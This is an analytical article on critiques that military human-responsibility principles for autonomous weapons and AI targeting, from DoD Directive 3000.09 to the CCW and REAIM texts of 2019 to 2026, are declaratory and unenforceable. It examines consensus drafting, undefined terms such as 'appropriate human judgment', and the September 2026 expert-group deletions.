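# Critiques of military human responsibility principles as declaratory and unenforceable

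## What the principles say and what the critics claim

A human responsibility principle is a statement by states that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, whatever part a machine plays. Governments have adopted several such statements as their armed forces acquired weapons that can find and strike targets on their own and software that identifies targets for people to approve. None of the international statements creates a legal duty. Critics call them declaratory, meaning that states announce a position without accepting new obligations, outside checks on their compliance, or penalties for falling short.

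### The law and the machines

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armies fight. It obliges them to spare civilians and to take precautions when they attack. Some of it comes from treaties, which bind the states that join them. Some is customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. A state that breaks either kind of rule acts illegally. A non-binding text creates only political expectations. A government that endorses one and then ignores it may be criticized by its partners, but it breaks no law by doing so.

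The principles overlap with international humanitarian law (IHL). Every text described below says that military users of AI must obey IHL. A state that deliberately bombs civilians with the help of an AI system violates IHL whether or not it has endorsed any of the principles. The dispute is over what the principles add to existing law.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, arguably met the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human, who formally decides. If a program sorts through surveillance data and lists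 twenty buildings, an officer approves twelve, and pilots bomb them, no autonomous weapon has been used, though the software has influenced every strike. The concern with the Harpy is that nobody chooses the particular target, while the concern with the list is how much thought goes into the officer's choice, so rules for one kind of system may not cover the other.

### The texts

The oldest text is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It applies to both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Designers must build both kinds so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, except for a few exempt uses,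 such as operator-supervised defense of a base against a sudden attack.

The department reissued the directive in January 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in its annotated copy that the sentence on human judgement had not changed, and that the phrase had been central to the US position in talks at the United Nations. An unnamed official quoted by the Department of Defense called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), explicitly states that personnel will use judgement and care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities", a statement taken from ethical principles the department adopted in 2020.

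A directive of this kind is an instruction to one department of one government. It gives other states no claim on the United States, and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active role in American drone strikes abroad. It also does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only advises a planner seems to fall outside it. The US government can also rewrite it at will, and in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to issue another update.

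In November 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed the first international text, eleven Guiding Principles. The CCW is the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, and its parties, who include the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them, had been drafting principles since 2018. *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Richard Moyes of the British campaign organisation Article 36, reproduces all eleven. Under principle (b), "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The parties added that this principle covers a weapon's whole life cycle. In principle (d) they called for accountability through "a responsible chain of human command and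 control".

The parties affirmed the Guiding Principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The principles were thus guidance for further negotiation, which the expert group was still conducting in 2026.

The third text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, is American in origin but open to other states. It was unveiled at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023), in an article of the same title, report that 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November of that year and that more joined in the following days. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration; Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not. Its operative phrase, which is close to that of principle (d), is that military use of AI needs to be accountable, including through use "within a responsible human chain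 of command and control".

The Declaration lists ten measures. Among other things, senior officials should oversee high-consequence systems, militaries should test systems throughout their life, and operators should have enough training to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking. The scope is far wider than that of the CCW principles because "military AI capabilities", as Steene and Jenks explain, include decision-support systems and even payroll software. They also make clear that the Declaration neither adds to nor alters the endorsing states' existing obligations under international law. Those states do, however, pledge that they "will" carry out the measures and publish "appropriate information" about how they do so.

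The remaining texts come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring governments together with companies, academics and civil society. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-organiser. In the Call to Action of REAIM (2023), the endorsers wrote that they would "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using AI. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives the number of endorsing states as 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, while Courthouse News reported 60. Both counts include the United States and China.

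The wording became more categorical at the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) states that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines", and names decision-support systems for combat among the uses that deserve particular attention. The South Korean Foreign Ministry counted 61 supporting states; China was not among them. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024), India and Israel attended but also declined to support it, and the organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

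The third and most detailed of the three texts, the Pathways to Action of REAIM (2026), came out of a February summit in A Coruña, Spain. It says that "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms) bear legal and ethical responsibility" and that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The endorsers also encourage clear chains of command, so that particular people answer for each operation.

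The A Coruña declaration also has the fewest endorsers. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the time, and that the United States and China did not. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies; other attendees blamed strained relations between Washington and Europe. Three weeks later RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, still without the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

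### The critique

Objections came as early as the first summit. Human rights experts and academics remarked on the day of the 2023 Call to Action that it was not legally binding and did not deal with worries such as AI-guided drones, as the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported. Other complaints have joined these since. Put together, they make an argument with five premises:

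1. The texts contain no more than every endorsing state could already accept.
2. Their key terms have no definition.
3. Nobody can check whether a state complies.
4. Nobody penalises a state for a breach.
5. Military practice has gone on unaffected.

Critics conclude that the principles do not constrain the states that endorse them.

The critics' first premise means that no government had to give anything up. Moyes, for example, thinks the opening principle of 2019, under which IHL applies to autonomous weapons, adds nothing because no state in the talks had argued otherwise. He is less critical of principle (b). Article 36's commentary finds some use in affirming that accountability cannot pass to a machine, given how loosely people on all sides had been talking, but adds that this could arguably be taken for granted.

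Complaints about definitions mostly concern the adjectives, such as "appropriate" and "meaningful". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised US directive a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities dating from 2012, and singled out the sentence on "appropriate levels of human judgment". Three years later, Just Security reported that the phrase still had no formal or agreed definition. Rival phrases such as "meaningful human control" also lack one. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* acknowledges that even "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" are open to a range of interpretations, and offers working descriptions of both.

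The third premise concerns verification, which is how one party to an agreement finds out whether another is keeping it. The international texts do not provide for inspections. Under the Political Declaration, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its AI systems, but Steene and Jenks stress that the measure does not call for access by anyone else. REAIM's 2026 text includes voluntary measures for building trust between states, and states are to share information on their policies "where consistent with national security".

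Critics point out that the international texts name no body to hear complaints and set no consequences for failing to follow the principles. A commander who uses an AI system to commit a war crime may still be prosecuted, but under IHL and criminal law, which would apply even if the principles did not exist.

For their last premise, about what armies do, critics point to the spread of AI-assisted targeting in recent wars. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, some of them warned that such targeting may now move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

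These premises are connected, and much of the argument depends on the second. If nobody knows what "appropriate" judgement is, an inspector with full access to a command post could not say whether the officers there had exercised it, and a penalty requires someone to establish a breach. To get from the first four premises to the conclusion, the argument also needs an unstated assumption that a rule restrains a state only if it has definite content and breaking it has consequences. One could accept all four premises and still think that officers will follow a standard because their training and manuals contain it. The fifth premise is meant to provide evidence for the assumption, but this requires comparing what armies have done with what they would have done without the principles, which is hard to do.

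Critics also draw two different conclusions, which are easy to confuse. The weaker is that the principles do not constrain states by themselves. Someone can believe this and still welcome the principles as a first draft. The stronger is that the principles do harm because they take the place of law. Moyes gave an early example. Some states had promised to work for a political declaration on autonomous weapons, and in 2019 France and Germany presented the eleven Guiding Principles, text unchanged, as that declaration. In Article 36's reading, this let those states argue that they had kept their promise. The stronger conclusion also assumes that states would have done more, or faced more pressure to do more, without the softer text.

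Defenders have two main replies. They argue that such principles shape the doctrine, training and procurement rules through which armies govern themselves. They also argue that states that have agreed on a norm and grown used to it may later accept it as binding law.

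## Consensus drafting and the charge of lowest-common-denominator language

The critics' first premise is that the texts contain only what every endorsing state could already accept. This is partly a claim about how diplomats write them. Any one of the 128 parties to the CCW can block a decision by withholding consent. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, drew the usual inference that any deal would probably rest on "a low common denominator".

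Critics argue that consensus drafting lets the least willing state set the content. Other governments may want more, but every addition needs that state's agreement, and it agrees only to what it has already accepted. The finished text therefore requires nothing new of that state, and nothing of the others beyond what they were already prepared to do.

One test for lowest-common-denominator language is whether a sentence rules out anything a party was doing or planning when it agreed. A rule that no weapon may search for targets for more than an hour would pass if one party had a drone built to circle for six hours, but a rule that armies must obey the law would not, since no government admits to planning to break it.

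The test is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what armies are planning and have to rely on what governments say in the negotiations. The result also holds only for the date of the agreement, since a sentence that required no government to give anything up in 2019 might forbid something that a government badly wants ten years later.

### Four principles of 2019

Richard Moyes's commentary for Article 36 discusses the eleven Guiding Principles paragraph by paragraph, so readers can apply the test to them.

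Principle (a), on the application of international humanitarian law (IHL), fails to add anything, since nobody had disputed it. Moyes suspects that some delegations were relieved to have something incontestable to put in their statements. He also thinks the principle does some harm, because it sounds comprehensive but narrows the discussion by leaving out human rights law, which matters when police or soldiers use weapons outside an armed conflict.

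Principle (b), on retaining human responsibility, also fails if judged only by its effect on conduct, since no party was planning to hold a weapon legally responsible. But Moyes finds it useful in argument. The rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, is a duty of people. Opponents of autonomous weapons had begun objecting that such weapons could not apply the rule. That objection treats the machine as the one with the duty, and a commander looking for an excuse could do the same. Moyes sees less use in the added sentence about the weapon's whole life cycle, because the parties did not explain how autonomy might strain the link between a commander's responsibility and accountability.

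Principle (d) calls for a responsible chain of human command. Every army already has a chain of command, so it is hard to see what plan this principle excluded. Moyes credits it with answering a common objection to autonomous weapons, that nobody would be accountable for what they do. If accountability runs through the chain of command, any gap is the fault of the people who organised the chain.

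Moyes thinks there is a better objection, which the principle does not address. Suppose an officer has authority to release a weapon that searches a whole district for a day, and it destroys an ambulance. The chain of command is intact and the officer is accountable, but could not reasonably have controlled the outcome. Moyes fears that armies will get used to such arrangements, until accountability is spread so widely through the institution that nobody bears it. He saw signs of this in papers that Britain and Australia had submitted to the talks.

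Under principle (e), states must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, already obliges its parties to do this. The CCW parties added that the principle applies "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so a state outside the Protocol took on no new obligation. Moyes reads the phrase as a way to avoid suggesting that the full duty is customary law, and concludes that the principle adds nothing of value. This is the clearest failure of the four, because the qualifier seems intended to prevent any state from acquiring a new duty.

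Principle (g), which has no such qualifier, provides that risk assessments and measures to reduce risk "should be part of" the design, development, testing and deployment of new technology in any weapon system. Moyes thinks it may be the only principle that adds something new, since a government could take it to cover sources of unpredictability, or harms that build up over many attacks, which IHL does not address. He attributes this to comparatively casual drafting. An army that made no such assessments would have had to start making them, so (g) comes closer to passing the test than any of the other four. Moyes also welcomes principle (c), which ties human-machine interaction to legal compliance and the context of use, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work.

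The charge is incomplete, because a government with a veto can insist on adding its own views as well as striking out whatever it dislikes. Principle (h), for example, recommends considering how the new technology could help in upholding the law, an idea that came mainly from the United States. Moyes regards the principle as a political counterweight to the suggestion that autonomy in weapons has only bad effects.

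### From the December draft to the September report

In 2023 the CCW parties gave the expert group a new mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it as delegations commented. The successive drafts show what language was removed.

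The GGE on LAWS recorded in the opening paragraph of its *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) that it had "provisionally found consensus" on the wording, with the proviso that no part was final until the group reached consensus on the whole. Any delegation could therefore reopen any sentence until then.

The December draft was already open to the critics' charge. Most of its sentences with mandatory verbs restated IHL. For example, they prohibited attacking civilians with autonomous weapons and using any such weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Where it went further than IHL, the draft usually used "should". It recommended that states limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. It also recommended that they ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance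 by learning in real time, and that someone can deactivate it in time. These measures would pass the test for any army planning a weapon without such limits, but only as recommendations.

One notable exception was the last paragraph of the section on prohibitions, under which all of these rules and measures "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of the weapons. The word "must" here applied to the people who build the weapons as well as those who use them in battle.

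Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that delegations discussed this version in March 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts from June, July and September. The text was eventually weakened, but when the final session opened it was stronger than the December version, with new provisions to ensure that the weapons are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

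The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus at the end of that week. Human Rights Watch listed most of what had gone, and the Washington Post reported the rest, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The deletions were:

- Predictability and reliability.
- Explainability and traceability, which would help investigators to work out how a system reached a targeting decision and who was responsible if it went wrong.
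- Ethical considerations. The December draft had called for "due regard" to them in the same paragraph as the chain of command.
- Design and development, including the mandatory sentence described above.
- International law beyond IHL. The December draft had required compliance with "international law, in particular IHL", which left room for the human rights law that Moyes had missed in 2019. In den Bosch described the final wording a little more broadly, as the law "applicable in armed conflict".
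- Human review, before an attack, of military targets identified by AI.

How much the last deletion matters depends on what "review" meant. Requiring a person to check each target would have outlawed much of what counts as an autonomous weapon, but requiring a person to assess in advance what kinds of target the weapon may attack would not. The December wording was closer to the milder requirement, since it called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly of the effects of letting the system identify, select and engage. IHL already contains a duty to verify targets, and the deletion neither changed that duty nor clarified what it requires when a machine does the selecting. Lawyers were still working on that question, which was the subject of the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published a week before the session.

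Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on the changes. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that diplomats from the two countries spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had brought.

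A week later the CCW parties met to prepare for the Review Conference in November. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records differing views of the result. Austria's delegate called it "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France and the United States both said the group had run out of time on legal reviews of weapons that an army has modified. The December draft had also included a paragraph on those reviews.

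Türkiye provided the most direct evidence for the charge. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate agreed to join the consensus on the last day of the expert group's session on the "clear understanding" that the elements created no new legal obligations. Türkiye understood every "must" in the text to reflect duties that states already had, and the references to control and human judgement to set no standard beyond existing IHL. The delegate added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. Critics usually have to infer that a government agreed to a text because it changed nothing, but Türkiye stated this on the record as a condition of its consent.

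Russia took a similar position at the preparatory meeting. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take.

The report is still more substantial than the 2019 principles. It includes the parties' first agreed characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, along with measures to reduce risk. In den Bosch called the outcome "monumental", and India's delegate said the elements made the eleven Guiding Principles concrete. Despite its objections, Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations because it still requires human control and judgement and restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL. It is doubtful that the text would have stopped any party from doing something it planned, since Türkiye could accept it while denying that it changed anything.

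The deletions support the claim that the least willing states set the content, but they count against the broader suspicion that non-binding language never has any effect. Two major powers had no reason to spend 15 hours removing words they thought wouldn't matter. They may have expected the words to turn up in a later treaty, for which this text was the obvious starting point, or expected other governments to quote "predictable" and "explainable" back at them after a bad strike.

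### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW is a framework convention whose rules on particular weapons are in five separate protocols. At the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, the parties had to decide whether to start negotiating a sixth.

By Human Rights Watch's count in September, 76 states favoured treaty negotiations, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that on 22 October a group of 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for negotiations at the conference.

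The United States wanted to clarify existing law and preferred to leave controls largely to individual states. In September its delegate asked for a mandate of several years and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Drawing on reporting by NPR and Politico, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the Americans proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines on the first day of the November meeting. Russia objected to the agenda that day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued informally to get around the Russian veto.

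France, Germany and Britain took different positions. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes a joint statement of September 2025 in which France and Germany, but not Britain, said the draft elements were ready for negotiation. France and Germany also joined the October proposal without Britain. At the conference, France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel were among the states resisting binding rules.

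*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed record of how the mandate's wording changed during the week. The article is openly partisan, and Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Square brackets around the key words, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
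| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing IHL, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, around 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

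The conference adopted the last version. The parties will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but they left open whether it will be binding. An expert group will report back in 2028.

Most of the concessions came from the majority. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The supporters of a treaty, meanwhile, were afraid of going home with nothing. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as insisting that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". This is a weak bargaining position under a consensus rule, because governments that prefer a thin text to none will keep cutting it until a government content with no text stops objecting.

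Even so, the least willing states did not get everything they wanted. The expert group, which previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, must now produce the instrument itself. Its new mandate lasts two years, though the United States had asked for five. In September Russia had wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions", and the new mandate to "elaborate an instrument" goes slightly further. Løvold nonetheless concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, since either can still veto a binding result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.

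The majority had a way around the veto, but the states that complained of a diluted mandate had so far stayed with the consensus procedure. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the main campaign for a treaty, explains that under Article 8 of the CCW any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General. If a majority of the parties (now 65) agree, a negotiating conference open to all states follows. Panama's delegate had mentioned this option in September. Since 70 parties had endorsed negotiations, there may well have been enough votes, although a government that favours negotiations in principle might not vote to hold them over Russian and American objections.

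### Whether wide participation is worth thin content

States had a reason to keep drafting by consensus. South Korea's delegate argued in September that including all the major states keeps the work practical and effective, and Japan's delegate made much the same point. If the states with the largest arsenals stay out, a strict treaty may protect fewer civilians than a modest rule that everyone follows. This is the main reply to the charge of lowest-common-denominator language, but it assumes that the modest rule has some effect, which critics deny.

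Political scientists discuss this as a trade-off between depth and participation. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The test used above applies much the same idea to a single sentence. They were responding to scholars who were encouraged that states generally comply with their treaties. They argued that high compliance may only mean that governments promise what they already intended to do, and that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because states have more to gain by cheating. Perfect compliance by every endorser of the human responsibility principles would therefore be poor evidence, on its own, that the principles had done anything.

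A made-up example shows how wider participation can reduce a rule's depth. Suppose five states are negotiating a limit on how long a weapon may search for targets by itself, and the longest searches they want to allow are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 24 hours. If all five must accept the same limit, it will be 24 hours, which constrains none of them. If the least willing state leaves, the limit falls to 8 hours, and if the next least willing leaves too, it falls to 4. Each departure makes the rule stricter but leaves more weapons outside it.

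Michael Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the result depends on all states making the same commitment. If each of the five states could accept its own limit, the 24-hour state could join without loosening the rule for the 1-hour state.

The CCW could work somewhat like this, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. Russia could let others write a protocol on autonomous weapons and then stay out. But consensus lets every party veto a protocol it would never have to join, so the low common denominator seems to come from the consensus rule more than from the number of parties. A government may want to veto a protocol even if it does not plan to join. India's delegate warned in September against stigmatising new technology, which a protocol could do whether or not India joined. Türkiye denied that the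 expert group's wording reflected customary law, which can bind even a state that has never signed the relevant treaty.

The French idea of a hybrid document can be read as an attempt to avoid the trade-off, since states could agree on some provisions as law and others as policy. Switzerland had signalled in September that it was open to such a combination, though its goal was still a legally binding instrument.

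The REAIM summits are a better test of the trade-off because no state can veto their texts by refusing to endorse them. About 60 states endorsed each of the 2023 and 2024 texts, but only 45 endorsed the 2026 text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out that the 2026 text is also the first that neither the United States nor China supported.

The most detailed text attracted the fewest endorsers, which at first sight is what the trade-off predicts. This also fits Yasmin Afina's remark about uneasy governments.

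But the 2026 text was not very deep. Its drafters took up only two of the five core recommendations of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that had reported in September 2025. According to RSIS, they left out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

The Spanish Foreign Ministry's list of endorsers also does not very closely match how strong a commitment each government favors. It includes Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye, which EU diplomats counted among the opponents of binding rules in November, but not Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, which were leading the campaign for a treaty. If governments had stayed away mainly because the text went too far, one would expect something closer to the reverse. Politics probably explains part of the decline in endorsements. RSIS cites worsening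 relations between China and the United States, as well as the strain between Washington and Europe, where governments had spent the preceding weeks worrying that the Americans might annex Greenland.

The 2026 summit therefore weakens the reply more than it supports it. Thin content is meant to keep the major military powers involved, but neither superpower endorsed the fairly thin text that other states accepted in A Coruña. RSIS still sees a future for the summits, because the Netherlands and South Korea started them and middle powers could keep them going, but it recommends that they move away from outcome documents and work on putting concrete limits into practice.

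## Undefined terms: human responsibility, judgement and control

The critics' second premise is that the principles' key terms are undefined. Consensus drafting helps explain why, because governments that disagree about how much a person must do before a weapon fires can still endorse the same sentence if it uses a word that each interprets differently.

"Appropriate" is vague, since people can agree that it means suited to the circumstances and still disagree about what the circumstances require. "Responsibility" is ambiguous between at least two quite different meanings, so delegates can argue about it for years without noticing that they are discussing different things.

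### Responsibility and accountability

"Responsibility" can mean being in control, as when a driver is responsible for steering a car, or having to answer for a result, as when a dog's owner is responsible for a bite that happened while the owner was asleep. Bonnie Docherty objected in 2019, in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, that the principles used the word in both senses. It meant legal responsibility in the principle on accountability, now principle (d), but human control in what is now principle (b).

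Principle (b) requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems. On the loosest reading, a state complies as long as someone is legally answerable for the decision to switch the weapon on. On the strictest reading, people must make every decision to use force, which rules out any weapon that picks its own targets. The parties' stated reason for the principle, that accountability cannot pass to a machine, favours the loose reading but does not exclude the strict one.

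"Accountability", which also appears in the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts, has a similar range of meanings. In the weakest sense, a superior can name the officer in charge and demand an explanation. In the strongest, someone is fairly to blame for each unlawful death because they could have foreseen and prevented it. Moyes's officer, whose weapon searches a district for a day and then destroys an ambulance, is accountable only in the weak sense. A criminal court might well acquit an officer who neither intended nor foresaw the strike. An army could therefore satisfy the weak sense by appointing somebody to take the blame.

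The ambiguity remained seven years later. The expert group's June 2026 draft called for a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, pointed out in the Lieber Institute article on target selection that this could mean either that a human must answer for the legal assessment, even if a machine carries out parts of it, or that only a human may make it. Sari thinks only the first reading is tenable and attributes the stricter one to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as a guardian of IHL.

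### Judgement and control

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" a requirement of weapon design. A weapon could meet that requirement even if the officer using it on a given day hardly thought, though the officer might still be breaking other rules.

A strict reading of the judgement requirement would have an operator judge each engagement, but the directive does not go that far. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, stressed that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, made a similar point about the 2023 version, which prohibits no particular type of system and only determines which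 ones need extra review. On a loose reading, then, the senior officials who approve the weapon and the commander who launches it may together supply all the judgement required.

In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. Human Rights Watch objected that the directive does not make clear who will determine the right level. It also noticed that the 2023 version had replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was not intentional.

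The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from campaigners for a treaty. Article 36 began promoting it in 2013 as a legal requirement for individual attacks, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still calls the need for it urgent. Read strictly, the phrase means that a person who understands the target and its surroundings approves each attack and can call it off, but it can also mean only that somebody who knew roughly what the weapon would do chose to activate it. This vagueness helped the phrase spread, because governments with opposing views could all use it to discuss control.

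A ban written in demanding language can also cover few weapons. China would prohibit outright only "unacceptable" systems, those without meaningful human involvement. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains that a weapon must meet all of China's criteria to fall under the ban, so missing one is enough to escape it.

The expert group's drafts combined the rival terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to a Reuters report on the March talks carried by Al-Monitor (2026), the phrase described a measure for ensuring that autonomous weapons comply with IHL. That purpose provides some basis for judging what is appropriate, which the American sentence lacks. But Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that delegations debated the phrase's meaning during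 the September 2025 session, and RSIS (2026) still listed the role of human judgement and control among the fundamental disagreements the following March.

Türkiye gave the loosest reading on the record. In the United Nations transcript of the final session, its delegate denied that references to control and judgement require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and said that a weapon could act autonomously within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. This is a reasonable objection to requiring constant supervision, but it leaves open how broad those parameters may be. They could limit a weapon to one particular radar or allow it to destroy any armoured vehicle in a province.

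The ICRC's reading is much stricter. ICRC (2026) starts from the fact that an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where. In Sari's summary of the ICRC's position, only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon they must do so before activation. The user must therefore be satisfied then that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon operates.

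### Which weapons the words apply to

Even a precise standard of human control would leave states arguing about which weapons it governs. The expert group dropped "identify" from its characterisation of autonomous weapons in May 2025 and restored it in December, so that a weapon had to identify, select and engage a target to qualify. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thinks the dispute over this word missed the point, because people and machines share both identification and selection. Before launch, people decide what sort of object the weapon should look for and how close a match it needs. The weapon then finds a particular object that fits. Sari also observes that most definitions rely on target selection, but there is no authoritative account of what it involves.

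In September 2026, the group agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 25 of its report. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Sari judged this wording a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, October 2026).

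Sari's main concern is "operating together", which replaced a requirement in earlier drafts that the components be functionally integrated. Under the old wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new wording meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one drone might spot a vehicle, a distant computer might match it to a target profile, and the nearest launcher might fire. A minute later, three other machines could do the same jobs. If a weapon system is whatever components happen to be operating together, it may be impossible to say in advance what belongs to it.

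The word "capable" broadens the scope further. Read literally, it could cover a sensor or a computer merely because it might contribute to an autonomous attack. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this breadth, but does not regard it as necessarily a flaw.

The chair intended the emphasis on capability. Before the paragraph was adopted, he recorded that the group had considered and rejected proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function. A drone built to destroy radars would therefore seem to qualify if it can also kill the crew. The ICRC was happier than Sari with the definition, at least in its July form. In a working paper for the final session, it called the definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it (ICRC,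 2026). The two assessments are compatible, since a definition can cover the clear cases well and still leave borderline cases uncertain. Türkiye understood the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

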